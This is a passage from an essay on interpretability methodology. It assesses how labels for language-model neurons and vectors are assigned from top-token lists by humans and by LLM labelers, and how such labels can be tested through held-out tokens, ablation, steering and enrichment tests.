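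The more recent *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying top-token lists, but its labelers were mostly runs of a language model. It split the rows of the output embedding matrix into features and described each by its highest-scoring tokens. One author classed the features shown in the figures as coherent, ambiguous or defined by token form, such as capital letters. Three runs of a model then classified the same features from their top twenty tokens, without seeing the author's ratings.

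All three runs agreed on 93.4% of the 91 features. But they used the same model and prompt, so this is more like asking one person three times than asking three people. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human annotators who were asked some questions twice gave the same answer only 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69.

The comparison with the author is more informative. The majority vote of the runs matched the author's rating for 81.8% of the 99 feature appearances in the figures. Chance would account for much of this agreement, because the majority vote classed 76 of the 99 as coherent. If the author had used each of the three categories as often as the runs did, expected agreement would be about 63% and kappa about 0.5. When the ratings differed, the runs had usually chosen "coherent".

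### What disagreement means

Labelers may disagree because a list is vague, so low agreement doesn't prove that the neuron has no concept. In the Guide Labs study, lists that annotators rated as less coherent also got names that scored lower in the second phase, with a correlation of 0.42 for human labels. If labelers agree on most lists and disagree on a few, those few should probably get no label, or a less confident one.

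The labelers may also differ in knowledge or training, which matters for words like *upperparts*. These disagreements tend to cluster in specialist lists, and better definitions or a labeler with the right background can resolve them. If the same person labels the same list differently at different times, the rule is probably unclear. Repeating ten or twenty lists later in the session is a quick way to check for this.

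Sometimes two labelers choose different names and both are right. If a neuron promotes both legal terms and fish, one may write "law" and the other "fish". Two names can also describe the same tokens at different levels of detail, as "animals" and "pets" do. A measure that only checks whether the names match counts all of these cases as disagreements. Asking each labeler to mark the tokens that fit the other's name would show whether the names are compatible.

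Labelers should work independently before discussing the labels, and the paper should report their agreement from that stage. Discussion can improve the final labels, but agreement measured afterwards partly reflects persuasion. At the pace of the 2022 study, a second labeler would need about 14 hours to label 100 lists.

High agreement does not guarantee correct labels, because labelers who share a language and an education will also share many of their mistakes. They may also agree on themes that come from the vocabulary, so it makes sense to separately calculate agreement on token lists from random vectors. If labelers agree on names for those lists about as often as for the neurons' lists, their agreement provides no evidence about the neurons.

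## Using a language model as the labeler

At 8.5 minutes per list, one person would need about 5,200 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work, to label all 36,864 of GPT-2's value vectors. A researcher using a language model can label every component and publish all the labels, which removes one reason for printing only hand-picked examples. The labels can also be good, since raters in the Guide Labs study preferred machine names to human ones. But if the model tends to name themes that aren't there, that bias affects every label in the study, and labeling more lists won't average it out.

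### GPT-3 as a labeler in 2022

Millidge and Black tried machine labeling after labeling 960 singular vectors by hand. They estimated that labeling 50 vectors for every attention head would take a person about 100 hours in GPT-2 medium and 330 in GPT-2 XL. They tested two versions of GPT-3 and preferred the one trained to follow instructions, because the basic version often generated new lists instead of answering the question.

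The final prompt took the form of a transcript of correct answers to a verbal aptitude test. Each of its six worked examples had a list of 15 tokens, a question about what most of the words had in common, and an answer that either named a concept or read "these words have no shared semantic meaning". Four of the six had the negative answer, to offset GPT-3's tendency to name a concept even for unrelated words. The list to be labeled came after the examples.

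A second prompt, called the verifier, gave GPT-3 the tokens and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. A vector counted as interpretable only if GPT-3 named a concept and then confirmed it in response to the verifier prompt.

Millidge and Black applied this procedure to the first 30 singular vectors of the feed-forward weight matrices in the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2. Together, the three models have 72 layers with two such matrices each, which makes 4,320 vectors. The share rated interpretable often rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones.

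These rates depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. With too many positive examples, GPT-3 produced explanations for lists that had no theme, and with too many negative ones, it rejected every list. It also copied from the examples, so one example about fire could make it label every list "fire". Adding an example sometimes made the answers much worse. The reported share of interpretable vectors therefore depends partly on the mix of examples, which Millidge and Black could have changed without changing GPT-2.

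Sampling several answers and keeping the best one didn't help, because GPT-3 assigned high probability even to answers that were clearly wrong. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't change this until the answers became irrelevant.

Millidge and Black also had no ground truth. They found their own labels debatable and sometimes preferred GPT-3's, so they judged prompts mainly by looking at the answers for a few familiar lists. This is another form of selection, since it favors the prompt whose answers look right to its writers.

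Even the worked examples contain questionable answers. The first list is made up of common words and punctuation, and its answer is "most of these words are prepositions", but only five of the 15 tokens (*in, to, of, for, on*) are prepositions. One list in the verifier prompt is *balloons, balloon, Wind, feather, ray, flying, Wings, FAA, ream, Wind, Winged, egg, Balloon, Render, Render*. Ten of these tokens relate to air or flight (the FAA is the US aviation regulator), yet the prompt gives "no shared semantic meaning" as the correct interpretation. The rules also differed between prompts, since the main prompt specified a semantic theme, while "most of these words are verbs" counted as a valid answer in the verifier prompt.

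The verifier rejected some invented meanings but also some sensible labels. Millidge and Black concluded that it only partly corrected the bias toward calling vectors interpretable.

The machine labels also differed from the manual ones. When Millidge and Black labeled by hand, the first singular vector was usually uninterpretable, the middle ones were interpretable most often, and later ones less often. With machine labels, the share of interpretable vectors stayed at roughly 70–80% across all 30 positions, which Millidge and Black call "a major inconsistency". The different treatment of common words may explain the difference for the first vector, but it doesn't explain why the machine-labeled share didn't decline at later positions. Part of the decline in the manual labels may lie beyond position 30, since the manual labeling covered 40 positions.

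### How often a model describes a pattern that people can't see

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) used GPT-4o to label 2,224 attention heads and had people check a sample of the results. Their method, MAPS, multiplies a head's weights by the embedding matrices on both sides to get a score for every pair of input and output tokens. For each head, they listed the five highest-scoring outputs for each of the 30 input tokens that the head amplifies most. One head in Pythia-6.9B maps *week* to *month* and *months* to *year*, and GPT-4o described it as extending time periods.

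Elhelo and Geva asked GPT-4o to write only "Unclear" when it found no clear pattern, but it sometimes wrote a sentence saying that it had found none. They therefore counted every response containing the string "clear" as reporting no pattern. That rule would also match "a clear pattern" and "nuclear", and they treat their count of heads without a pattern as an upper bound. For some heads, GPT-4o stopped partway through its answer, so Elhelo and Geva ran those heads again. It probably stopped because the token lists contained strings that it treats as control markers.

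GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. Five graduate students then examined a random sample of 272 heads and looked for patterns apparent in at least 20 of the 30 mappings. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a pattern existed. In 87% of its errors, it described a pattern that the students couldn't see. When the students did see a pattern, GPT-4o described one 95% of the time.

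These figures allow an estimate of how often GPT-4o described a pattern for a head that had no visible one. GPT-4o was wrong on 20% of the sampled heads. It invented a pattern for 17.4% of the sample and missed a visible one in 2.6%. If the missed patterns are 5% of all visible patterns, then about 52% of the heads had a visible pattern and 48% did not. GPT-4o therefore invented patterns for about 17.4 / 48 ≈ 36% of the heads without a visible one. Because the published figures are rounded, this share could be anywhere from about 30% to 46%. About a quarter of GPT-4o's descriptions were of patterns that the students couldn't see.

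Some of these descriptions may have been reasonable. The students required 20 matching mappings and ignored patterns that appeared only in the input tokens, while GPT-4o had no such threshold and had to describe input patterns too. However, the students had GPT-4o's description in front of them, which may have helped them see patterns they would otherwise have missed.

An error rate of this size can change a study's conclusions. As with the 2022 annotators' coverage, the reported rate r depends on the true share t, the share s of real patterns that get a label, and the share f of patternless components that get one anyway:

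r = f + (s − f)t

Any real difference in t is therefore multiplied by s − f, which makes it look smaller. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.36, a fall from 80% to 50% in the share of real patterns would look like a fall from 83% to 66%. False labels may have flattened Millidge and Black's curve, although at these rates they wouldn't have removed the decline completely.

The formula can also correct a reported rate:

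t = (r − f) / (s − f)

For the 62% of heads that GPT-4o labeled, this gives (0.62 − 0.36) / (0.95 − 0.36) ≈ 44%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may report fewer patterns that aren't there. However, there seems to be no comparable figure for a current model, or for any model given token lists from random vectors. Many labeling pipelines also use small, cheap models, which may not share the improvements of the strongest ones.

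### Labeling prompts in 2025 and 2026

Many recent pipelines give the labeler more than a token list. *np_token-act-pair-logits* (2025), a labeling method on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the internal features of language models, adapts an OpenAI method that labels a neuron from the texts that activate it. Since May 2025, the labeler has also received the top tokens from the vocabulary projection, along with a request to be concise and omit phrases such as "phrases related to". Concise labels are easier to scan, but "code" sounds more certain than "phrases related to code".

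In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini label features from token lists alone. They gave it each feature's 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens, which avoided having to choose one end of the ranking. They compared these labels with labels based on activating texts for about 12,000 neurons and other features. The token-based labels were generally better at capturing a feature's effect on the model's output and worse at capturing what activates it.

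In the prompts they published for ROTATE, Avrahamy and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the top 50 tokens of each vocabulary channel and up to five texts, and asked it to "identify the common semantic or syntactic theme". This wording implies that a theme exists, and the prompt gives the model no way to report that there isn't one. Assuming a theme is more reasonable for ROTATE's channels than for ordinary neurons, but a channel may still lack one.

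A second prompt combined the channel descriptions into one description of the neuron, in at most 50 words. It banned vague phrases such as "various textual patterns" and called for the two or three most prominent patterns if the channels were truly diverse. The ban prevents lazy answers, but a vague answer may be the most accurate one if a neuron's channels have nothing in common. One neuron's description covers code, numerical identifiers, authorship, syllables such as "ug", Slavic word fragments and coupons. The neuron may respond to all of these, but such a broad description will fit many texts by chance. In the comparisons with other methods, Avrahamy and colleagues told the judging model that a description should win if at least one of its themes explained the example. They also told it not to favor longer descriptions.

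*Beyond Linear Concepts* treats its machine-written names more cautiously, as "hypotheses for inspection", but its naming prompt also gives the model no option to decline. The names came from the open-weight model Mistral Small, and some of them suggest that it needed that option. "Function words and metals" describes two groups with no obvious connection, and "Common English words" is not very specific. The researchers also matched similar clusters from two versions of a model, and one of the closest matches paired "Name beginnings" with "Equality symbols", so either the match is poor or at least one name is wrong.

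The study's separate prompt for classifying concepts allows the answer "unclear", but Mistral Small almost never gave that answer. The other three categories account for 99.9% of the 9,398 clusters from a Llama model and 100% of the 11,496 from a Qwen model. The clusters may be coherent, since the clustering method typically discards more than half of the tokens as noise, but the option to answer "unclear" provides little protection if the model almost never uses it.

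Other models do decline to name a pattern. Among 20 recent labels that Gemini 2.0 Flash produced for Neuronpedia, five suggest that it found no clear pattern: "unclear", "gibberish/randomness", "seemingly random tokens in running text", "seemingly random text and code snippets", and one that begins "Unclear, but it may be". Searching for "unclear" would find only two of the five. "Gibberish/randomness" could also mean that the feature detects gibberish, but the excerpt beside it is ordinary English prose.

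*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (Shin and Kim, 2026) made the check for coherence a separate part of the task. GPT-4o mini read the ten sentences that activated a feature most and marked the feature "Unlabelable" if they had no clear common thread. One feature that passed received the label "Rosetta & Rose Entities". Its example sentences mention translation software called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont Elementary, names that share the letters "Rose" but no obvious meaning. The label describes the spelling accurately, but a reader could mistake it for a concept.

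| Study | Labeling model | Evidence | If nothing is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millidge and Black | GPT-3 | 15 tokens | A fixed negative answer |
| Elhelo and Geva | GPT-4o | 30 tokens with five outputs each | "Unclear" |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 tokens and up to five texts | No option |
| *Beyond Linear Concepts* | Mistral Small | Up to 20 tokens, ten predicted tokens and four contexts | No option for names, "unclear" for types |
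| Shin and Kim | GPT-4o mini | Ten sentences | "Unlabelable" |

### What each safeguard catches

With an option to decline, the labeler doesn't have to name every list. The option works best as a fixed answer in a separate field from the label, so that nobody has to search free text to find the declined lists. The researcher should report how often the model declined. A rate near zero could mean that the lists are excellent or that the model fails to decline when it should.

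Mixing in random lists can show how often the model invents a theme. Tokens drawn independently from the vocabulary are better for this than the top tokens of random vectors, which will sometimes share a real theme because the vocabulary contains groups of related tokens. A model can easily label 1,000 random lists, enough to estimate a rate of 30% to within about three percentage points. Each list should go in a separate request, because earlier lists and answers could otherwise influence later ones, as the examples in GPT-3's prompt did.

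Repeated runs can reveal unstable labels, but not a mistake the model makes every time, such as GPT-3's certainty about wrong answers. *Beyond Linear Concepts* used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next token, so repeating the same prompt should give the same label. Shuffling the tokens or changing the worked examples is a more demanding test of stability.

Avrahamy and colleagues ran ROTATE four times on 50 neurons and found that the top tokens of matched channels overlapped by 80% on average. This shows that ROTATE finds much the same channels each time, but not that Gemini would give them the same names.

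A verifier rejects labels that don't fit their lists, but it also rejects some good ones. Suppose the labeler gives a label to 95% of lists with a theme and 36% of lists without one, and the verifier approves 90% of the good labels and half of the invented ones. The share of lists with an approved label is then about 86% for those with a theme and 18% for those without. If the verifier is the same model as the labeler, it may approve more of the invented labels, since what made a label seem plausible the first time can do so again. A different model is a better choice, although models trained on similar text may share some mistakes.

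Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, show how a follow-up test can confirm a false pattern. They found that language models distinguish some grammatical constructions that people don't recognize as distinct. They then simulated a linguist wrongly proposing that these constructions exist, and the tests overwhelmingly confirmed them. Agreement between a labeler and a verifier could be equally misleading.

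*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a stricter version of the verifier. A language model proposes what a feature detects, based on its top activating tokens and some texts. It then writes two kinds of counterexamples: texts that contain the proposed pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases that keep the reasoning but change the wording. These can show that the feature responds to something other than reasoning, whereas the 2022 verifier only checked whether a name fitted a list.

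A machine labeler can also work without being told which model or layer it is labeling. In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, the naming prompt gave the model's identity and the layer's depth, and for late layers it told the labeler to give heavy weight to the predicted next tokens. Names from different layers could therefore differ because of the instructions. To classify concept types, the researchers withheld the names, the model's identity and the depth, so the naming instructions can't explain the differences they found between layers.

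Researchers should publish the full prompts and the raw responses, including refusals. Millidge and Black published both, so readers can check their worked examples. Researchers should also report how many prompts they tried and how they chose among them. Avrahamy and colleagues compared several ways of combining channel descriptions on 20 neurons, reported how each performed, and then evaluated the chosen version on a sample of 150.

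## Testing a label on evidence the labeler did not see

A labeler chooses a name because it fits the listed tokens, so the fit is not evidence that the name is right. Rereading the tokens *auditor, evangel, vamp* and *sabot* won't show whether Miyashita's vector concerns authority or kinds of person, and neither will asking a second labeler who sees only the same list. Testing the name requires a prediction that could turn out wrong, about evidence that wasn't used to choose the name.

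### What a label predicts

Suppose a labeler reads the top thirty tokens of a value vector and writes "breakfast". If the label suits the vector, other breakfast words, such as *cereal* and *pancakes*, should also score high. The easiest test is to show the labeler ranks 1 to 30 and hold back ranks 31 to 60. If "breakfast" fits ten of the thirty held-back tokens but only one in a hundred tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the label applies beyond the tokens used to choose it. Spelling variants have to stay on the same side of the split, because *Toast* at rank 35 is not independent evidence if the labeler has already seen *toast*.

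This test shows whether the label fits the direction, but not whether the model uses the direction, since even a random vector that raises the score of *toast* will tend to raise that of *cereal* too.

The label also predicts how changing the neuron's activity will affect what the model writes. Making the neuron fire more strongly should lead the model to write more about breakfast, and switching it off should make breakfast words less likely in the places where it used to fire.

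The key determines when the neuron fires, so the token list doesn't directly support the common assumption that the neuron also fires in texts about breakfast. Researchers can test that assumption, however. The research group EleutherAI treats an explanation as a classifier that predicts whether a feature is present in a context. Suppose a neuron fires on 200 of 10,000 passages. Someone who knows only the label picks 150 passages where they expect it to fire, and it fires on 120 of them. The label's precision is 120/150, or 80%, and its recall is 120/200, or 60%. A label that is too narrow will usually have low recall, and one that is too broad will have low precision.

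A label can pass one of these tests and fail another. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly in sentences about business and financial competition, and that pushes the model toward words about war. The label "war" correctly describes the feature's effect but not when it is active. Considering both suggests phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

Descriptions based on a feature's top tokens often differ from those based on the texts that activate it. Researchers manually compared the two for 100 features from the model Gemma-2-2B, using only descriptions that had passed tests of both kinds. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the token-based description was more general, for another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

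### Ten "safe" vectors

In 2022, Geva and colleagues ran an early test of whether labels match the vectors' effect on a model's output. They reasoned that if value vectors promote concepts, turning on vectors for harmless concepts should make a model less toxic. They searched the top-thirty token lists of the 98,304 value vectors in the 24-layer version of GPT-2 for words such as "safe" and "peace". They then picked ten vectors with coherent lists, which took less than five minutes. They fixed the coefficients of these vectors at 3, a relatively high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts that tend to produce extremely toxic text.

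For comparison, they chose ten other vectors automatically. They ran each vector's top thirty tokens through the Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity, and drew ten at random from the vectors that scored below 0.1. They also used the service to score the model's completions. The table also gives perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

| Intervention | Toxic completions | Perplexity |
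|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors chosen by toxicity score | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing, an existing method | 37.2% | 23.9 |

The hand-picked vectors cut toxic completions by 27.7 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the automatic choice. This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the model writes. It also supports interpreting vectors by their top tokens, since the researchers chose them from those tokens alone and correctly predicted a change in generated text.

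However, the result doesn't show that "safe" is the right name for any of the ten vectors. One of them has the top tokens *safe, neither, safer, course, safety, safe, Safe, apologize, Compact, cart*. Half of these are forms of "safe", but *Compact* and *cart* have nothing to do with safety. A fixed coefficient of 3 promotes the whole ranking, so *cart* is probably promoted about as much as *apologize*. Another of the picked vectors has the top tokens *free, fit, legal, und, Free, leg, pless, sound, qualified, Free*. These include several approving adjectives and some fragments, but no obvious reference to safety.

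The researchers turned on all ten vectors at once, so either of these two could have contributed nothing. Two of the other lists consist mostly of forms of "thank", and another of words like *should*, *MUST* and *ought*. A different label for the group, such as "polite or official language", also predicts less toxic text. To test which label fits better, a researcher could count safety words and polite phrases in the completions, or turn on each vector separately.

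The comparison between the two sets of ten is also uneven. The hand-picked vectors disturbed the model more, raising perplexity by 3.6 points compared with 2.1 for the automatic ones, and some of the fall in toxicity may come from that disturbance. All ten hand-picked vectors are in the upper half of the network. If the automatic choices were spread evenly over the layers, about half of them were in the lower half, where top tokens are a poorer guide to a vector's effect.

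The automatic set is also a single random draw. If each prompt is an independent trial, its fall of 5.8 points is about three standard errors, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain it. But another ten vectors with harmless lists might have done noticeably better or worse. A stronger control would use many sets of ten from the same layers, with equally coherent lists on a neutral subject such as units of measurement. If those sets reduced toxicity nearly as much at the same perplexity, the label "safe" would explain little of the reduction.

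### "Toxic" vectors and preference training

Later work looked instead for value vectors that promote toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied the same size of GPT-2. They started with a probe rather than token lists, training it to separate toxic from non-toxic comments using a dataset of 561,808 labeled comments. The probe reached 94% accuracy on held-out comments. They then looked for the value vectors closest in direction to the probe.

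The top tokens can serve as a test here because the probe had already picked out the vectors. Most of the tokens that Lee and colleagues print are insults, obscenities or words of contempt. One of the milder lists is *delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense*. Some tokens don't fit, such as *gad* and *thous*, but the lists largely confirm what the probe predicted.

The researchers tested a vector's effect by subtracting a scaled copy of it from the residual stream at the last layer while the model continued 1,199 toxic prompts. Subtracting a single value vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor preferred continuations over rejected ones, lowered the score to 0.208, so the single vector achieved about 60% of DPO's reduction. The researchers scaled the vector so that perplexity was close to the DPO-trained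 model's (23.30 and 23.34), which makes this comparison fairer than the one in the 2022 toxicity test.

The subtraction shows that the direction is toxic, but it doesn't show how much toxicity the neuron normally produces. The researchers applied the direction at the last layer with a strength they chose, whether or not the neuron was firing.

Lee and colleagues then examined what DPO had changed. The toxic value vectors were nearly identical before and after training, with cosine similarities above 0.99, but their neurons fired less on the same prompts. The researchers concluded that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place and shifts the residual stream away from the regions that activate them. In support, they multiplied the keys of the seven neurons closest to the probe by ten, which raised the DPO-trained model's toxicity from 0.208 to 0.458, about its level before training.

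This account leaves open how much of DPO's effect comes from reducing the activations of these neurons, even though the labels seem right. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured that share in four models. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of its toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, leaving all other neurons alone. If those neurons accounted for DPO's effect, toxicity should have fallen almost as far as it does under DPO.

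One set of neurons chosen as toxic consisted of the 256 value vectors most similar to a toxicity probe. The other set was smaller, and each of its vectors had at least one token in its top ten that GPT-4o judged toxic.

| Model | Neurons chosen by token list | Share of DPO's reduction | Share for the 256 closest to the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 1.96% | 3.14% |
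| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.41% | 2.47% |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.63% | 16.5% |

Even in GPT-2 medium, the toxic neurons account for less than a quarter of the reduction. In the newer models, the neurons chosen by their tokens account for less than 2%. "Toxic" may be an accurate label for each of these vectors, but an explanation of DPO that names only them leaves out most of the reduction.

Yang and colleagues found the rest spread over very many neurons. Between 52% and 58% of each model's neurons moved away from the toxic direction after DPO, and the others moved toward it. Adjusting all the neurons that had moved away reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did in Gemma-2-2B, somewhat less in Llama-3.1-8B, and more in the other two models.

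Many of these neurons would be hard to find by reading top tokens. Some value vectors point away from toxicity, so a negative coefficient makes them promote the toxic words at the bottom of their rankings. In GPT-2 medium, neurons of this kind make up 50.9% of those that moved away from the toxic direction. Only 6.9% have a value vector that points toward toxicity and a positive coefficient, the case Lee and colleagues described.

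The 256 toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium are only 0.26% of the total but still account for 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, roughly 90 times their share. This measurement covers only what DPO changes. The patched neurons kept firing at their new average levels, so the figures don't show how much toxicity would remain if those neurons were switched off completely.

### Removing a "fire" direction

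Researchers can also test a label by removing a vector from the weights. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix M as a sum of terms s_i u_i v_iᵀ, where s_i is a singular value and u_i and v_i are the paired directions. Removing one direction means subtracting its term:

M′ = M − s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Millidge and Black labeled a singular vector "fire" in an attention head in block 22 of GPT-2 medium. To test the label, they removed the vector and measured the change in the log-probability of "fire" on a prompt that strongly suggested that word. The log-probability fell much more than when they removed other singular vectors from the same head. It rose when they removed a vector labeled "ice", which fits their observation that the head treats fire and ice as opposites.

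Both results support the labels. The other vectors make a good control, because general damage to the head would have lowered the word's probability whichever vector they removed. But this is one word in one prompt, and "fire" was probably among the tokens that had suggested the label. A harder test would use words missing from the printed list, such as "ember" or "arson", in prompts written by someone who hadn't seen the list.

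Millidge and Black also report that removing a single direction rarely changes the model's overall behavior, because other heads and layers contribute to the same words. A label can therefore correctly describe a direction that has little effect on the model, much as with the toxic neurons.

### Whether the direction is a fixed object

A comment under Millidge and Black's post raises a different problem, which is that some singular vectors may not be definite enough to name. Suppose two of them have the same singular value s. Together they contribute s(u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ) to the matrix. Now rotate both pairs by the same angle θ:

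u_1′ = cos θ · u_1 + sin θ · u_2 and u_2′ = −sin θ · u_1 + cos θ · u_2

with the same formulas for v_1′ and v_2′. Multiplying out gives u_1′v_1′ᵀ + u_2′v_2′ᵀ = u_1v_1ᵀ + u_2v_2ᵀ, so the rotated vectors describe the matrix equally well. If v_1 promotes words about fire and v_2 promotes legal terms, a rotation by 45° gives one vector that promotes both and another that promotes legal terms while suppressing fire.

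Exact ties are rare in trained models, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. If a small change to the weights adds an amount e that links the two directions symmetrically, the vectors rotate by an angle θ given by

tan 2θ = 2e / (s_1 − s_2)

The singular values of Miyashita's vectors 13 and 14 are only 0.02 apart, so a change of e = 0.01 (about 0.2% of either singular value) rotates the vectors by 22.5°, enough to put some of each vector's tokens into the other's list. If the singular values were 1 apart, the same change would rotate the vectors by only about half a degree.

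It is unclear how much this affects Millidge and Black's labels. The commenter noted that nearly all the singular values in the post's graph of an attention head seemed to be about 10 or about zero, which would leave most of the vectors poorly defined. Another commenter suspected that the graph's scale hid real differences among the values. The clean lists are some evidence against severe mixing, because an arbitrary rotation should usually blend unrelated themes.

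A researcher can check for instability without judging what the tokens mean, by adding a little random noise to the matrix, repeating the decomposition and seeing whether the same top tokens appear again. If two vectors keep mixing, labeling or removing the plane they span makes more sense than naming each one separately.

### Testing sets of tokens chosen in advance

Enrichment tests reduce the labeler's freedom by fixing the possible concepts before anyone reads the ranking. The method comes from biology, where researchers use it to find out whether a known group of genes is unusually active in a sample. For a language model, the groups are sets of tokens, such as numbers, past-tense verbs or first names. The test checks whether a set's tokens are concentrated near the top of a vector's ranking.

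The method keeps a running sum down the ranking, which rises at each token in the set and falls at each token outside it. The step sizes are set so that the sum ends at zero. The score is the sum's highest value.

For example, a "food" set might have three members, *coffee*, *toast* and *jam*, which rank first, second and fourth among ten tokens. Each food token adds 1/3, and each of the other seven subtracts 1/7.

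| Rank | Token | Step | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coffee | +0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | toast | +0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | engine | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| 4 | jam | +0.33 | 0.86 |
| 5–10 | six other tokens | −0.14 each | 0 |

The score is 0.86. Three tokens can occupy ten ranks in 120 ways, and the score reaches 0.86 only when all three are in the top four, which can happen in four ways. A random ordering would therefore do this well with probability 4/120, or about 3%.

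With a real model, the walk covers the whole vocabulary, so the test uses far more of the ranking than the top thirty tokens and can correct a label based on them. Researchers applied the method to features of the smallest GPT-2 and found one whose top tokens suggested "two capital letters after a space". The full ranking showed that the feature raised tokens in capitals much more generally, a set of 2,775 tokens.

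A high score doesn't prove that the set matches the feature's concept. In the same analysis, another feature scored well for common American boys' names, but those names were not its most promoted tokens. It also promoted titles such as *Mr* and suppressed words associated with women, so it seems to concern gender more broadly. The sets can also contain errors. An automatic tagger had labeled *Viking* and *String* as verbs ending in "-ing", and the feature for such verbs correctly did not promote them.

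The 3% in the worked example is also accurate only if tokens are independent, so the scores of random vectors would be a fairer baseline. If researchers tested five sets on every value vector in the smallest GPT-2, about 6,000 tests would reach the 3% level by chance, so a search of the whole model needs a much stricter threshold.

### The shape of the scores

The distribution of a vector's scores can show whether a short list could describe the vector. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses this distribution to distinguish three kinds of neuron. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and leave most others nearly unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the probability of a coherent set, such as tokens that contain an open parenthesis. Partition neurons divide much of the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the probability of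 tokens that begin with a space and lowering the probability of those that don't.

Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, because a few tokens have extreme scores. Their skewness distinguishes them. Avrahamy and colleagues define it like kurtosis but with a third power instead of a fourth, so it is positive when the extreme scores are mostly at the top and negative when they are mostly at the bottom. Partition neurons have high variance rather than high kurtosis.

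If a vector gave thirty of GPT-2's tokens the same positive score and all the others zero, its kurtosis would be about 1,700 and its skewness about 41. If it gave half of the vocabulary one score and the other half a lower one, its kurtosis would be 1 and its skewness 0. A list of the top thirty tokens would describe the first vector completely, but for the second it would be an arbitrary sample from some 25,000 tied tokens, and any pattern a labeler noticed, such as four foods in the list, would be a coincidence.

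These measures can be computed without anyone reading the tokens, but someone still has to choose the cutoffs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) set the number of partition neurons at 1,000, which gave a variance threshold of 0.0007. It then set the kurtosis threshold at 230.9736 above the value for a normal distribution, high enough to keep the categories from overlapping. The kurtosis threshold is given to four decimal places, but it depends on the choice of a round number of partition neurons.

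The paper also adapts the test for neurons whose coefficient is a product of two numbers. Skewness alone doesn't show whether such a neuron promotes or suppresses its tokens, so it combines skewness with the direction of the two input vectors that determine the coefficient.

Shape can rule out a label, but it can't confirm one, since the tokens with extreme scores may be unrelated.

### Matching descriptions to amplified text

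Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed a test of the description itself that can run on thousands of components. They amplify a feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", using three prompts at four strengths to produce twelve short texts. They do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judging model, GPT-4o mini, then reads the description and all three sets of texts and picks the set that matches the description. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

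A second test checks whether the description predicts what activates the feature. Another model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five, so an uninformative description would pass about half the time.

| | Output test, Gemma-2 features | Output test, Llama-3.1 neurons | Input test, Llama-3.1 neurons |
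|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from guessing | 33% | 33% | about 50% |
| Descriptions from top tokens | 56.5% | 45.8% | 71.2% |
| Descriptions from activating texts | 49.2% | 36.9% | 85.6% |

The Gemma-2 features come from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. The Llama-3.1 results are for ordinary feed-forward neurons, which are closer to the value vectors that people usually label this way. The machine-written descriptions based on top tokens do worse on the input test, but still clearly better than guessing.

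The absolute success rates are modest. If the judge recognizes the right texts for a share q of the neurons and guesses for the rest, its success rate is q + (1 − q)/3. A rate of 45.8% therefore means q is about 19%. For the Gemma-2 features, q is about 35%. Some of the shortfall is probably due to the test rather than the descriptions. The researchers call the output test fairly noisy and suggest that feed-forward layers may be harder to steer because each makes only a gradual change.

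Token-based descriptions also have a built-in advantage in the output test. Amplifying a vector in the last layer adds to the output the same scores that produced the token list, apart from normalization, so it is unsurprising if those tokens appear in the text. The test is more informative for earlier layers, where later blocks can transform or counteract what the vector adds, and these descriptions do worst in those layers.

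The same study used token lists to predict which inputs would activate "dead" features, which had not been active on any text in a large sample. For each of 1,850 such features in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers tried about 1,600 prompts built from its top and bottom tokens or its description. In the residual stream, 62% of the dead features became active on at least one prompt, compared with 9.1% in the feed-forward layers. The labeler couldn't have fitted these predictions to known activations, but with so many attempts per feature, some could have succeeded by chance. A comparison with prompts made from random tokens would show how much the lists helped.

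The choice of alternatives also limits what a pass in the output test shows. Two random features usually have little in common with the one being tested, so a roughly correct description can pass. For example, "food" would probably pass against features for law and sports even if the neuron promoted only breakfast words. Replacing the random features with closely related ones, such as "dinner" and "restaurants", would test whether the description is specific enough to serve as a name.

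## What to report so that a reader can judge the label

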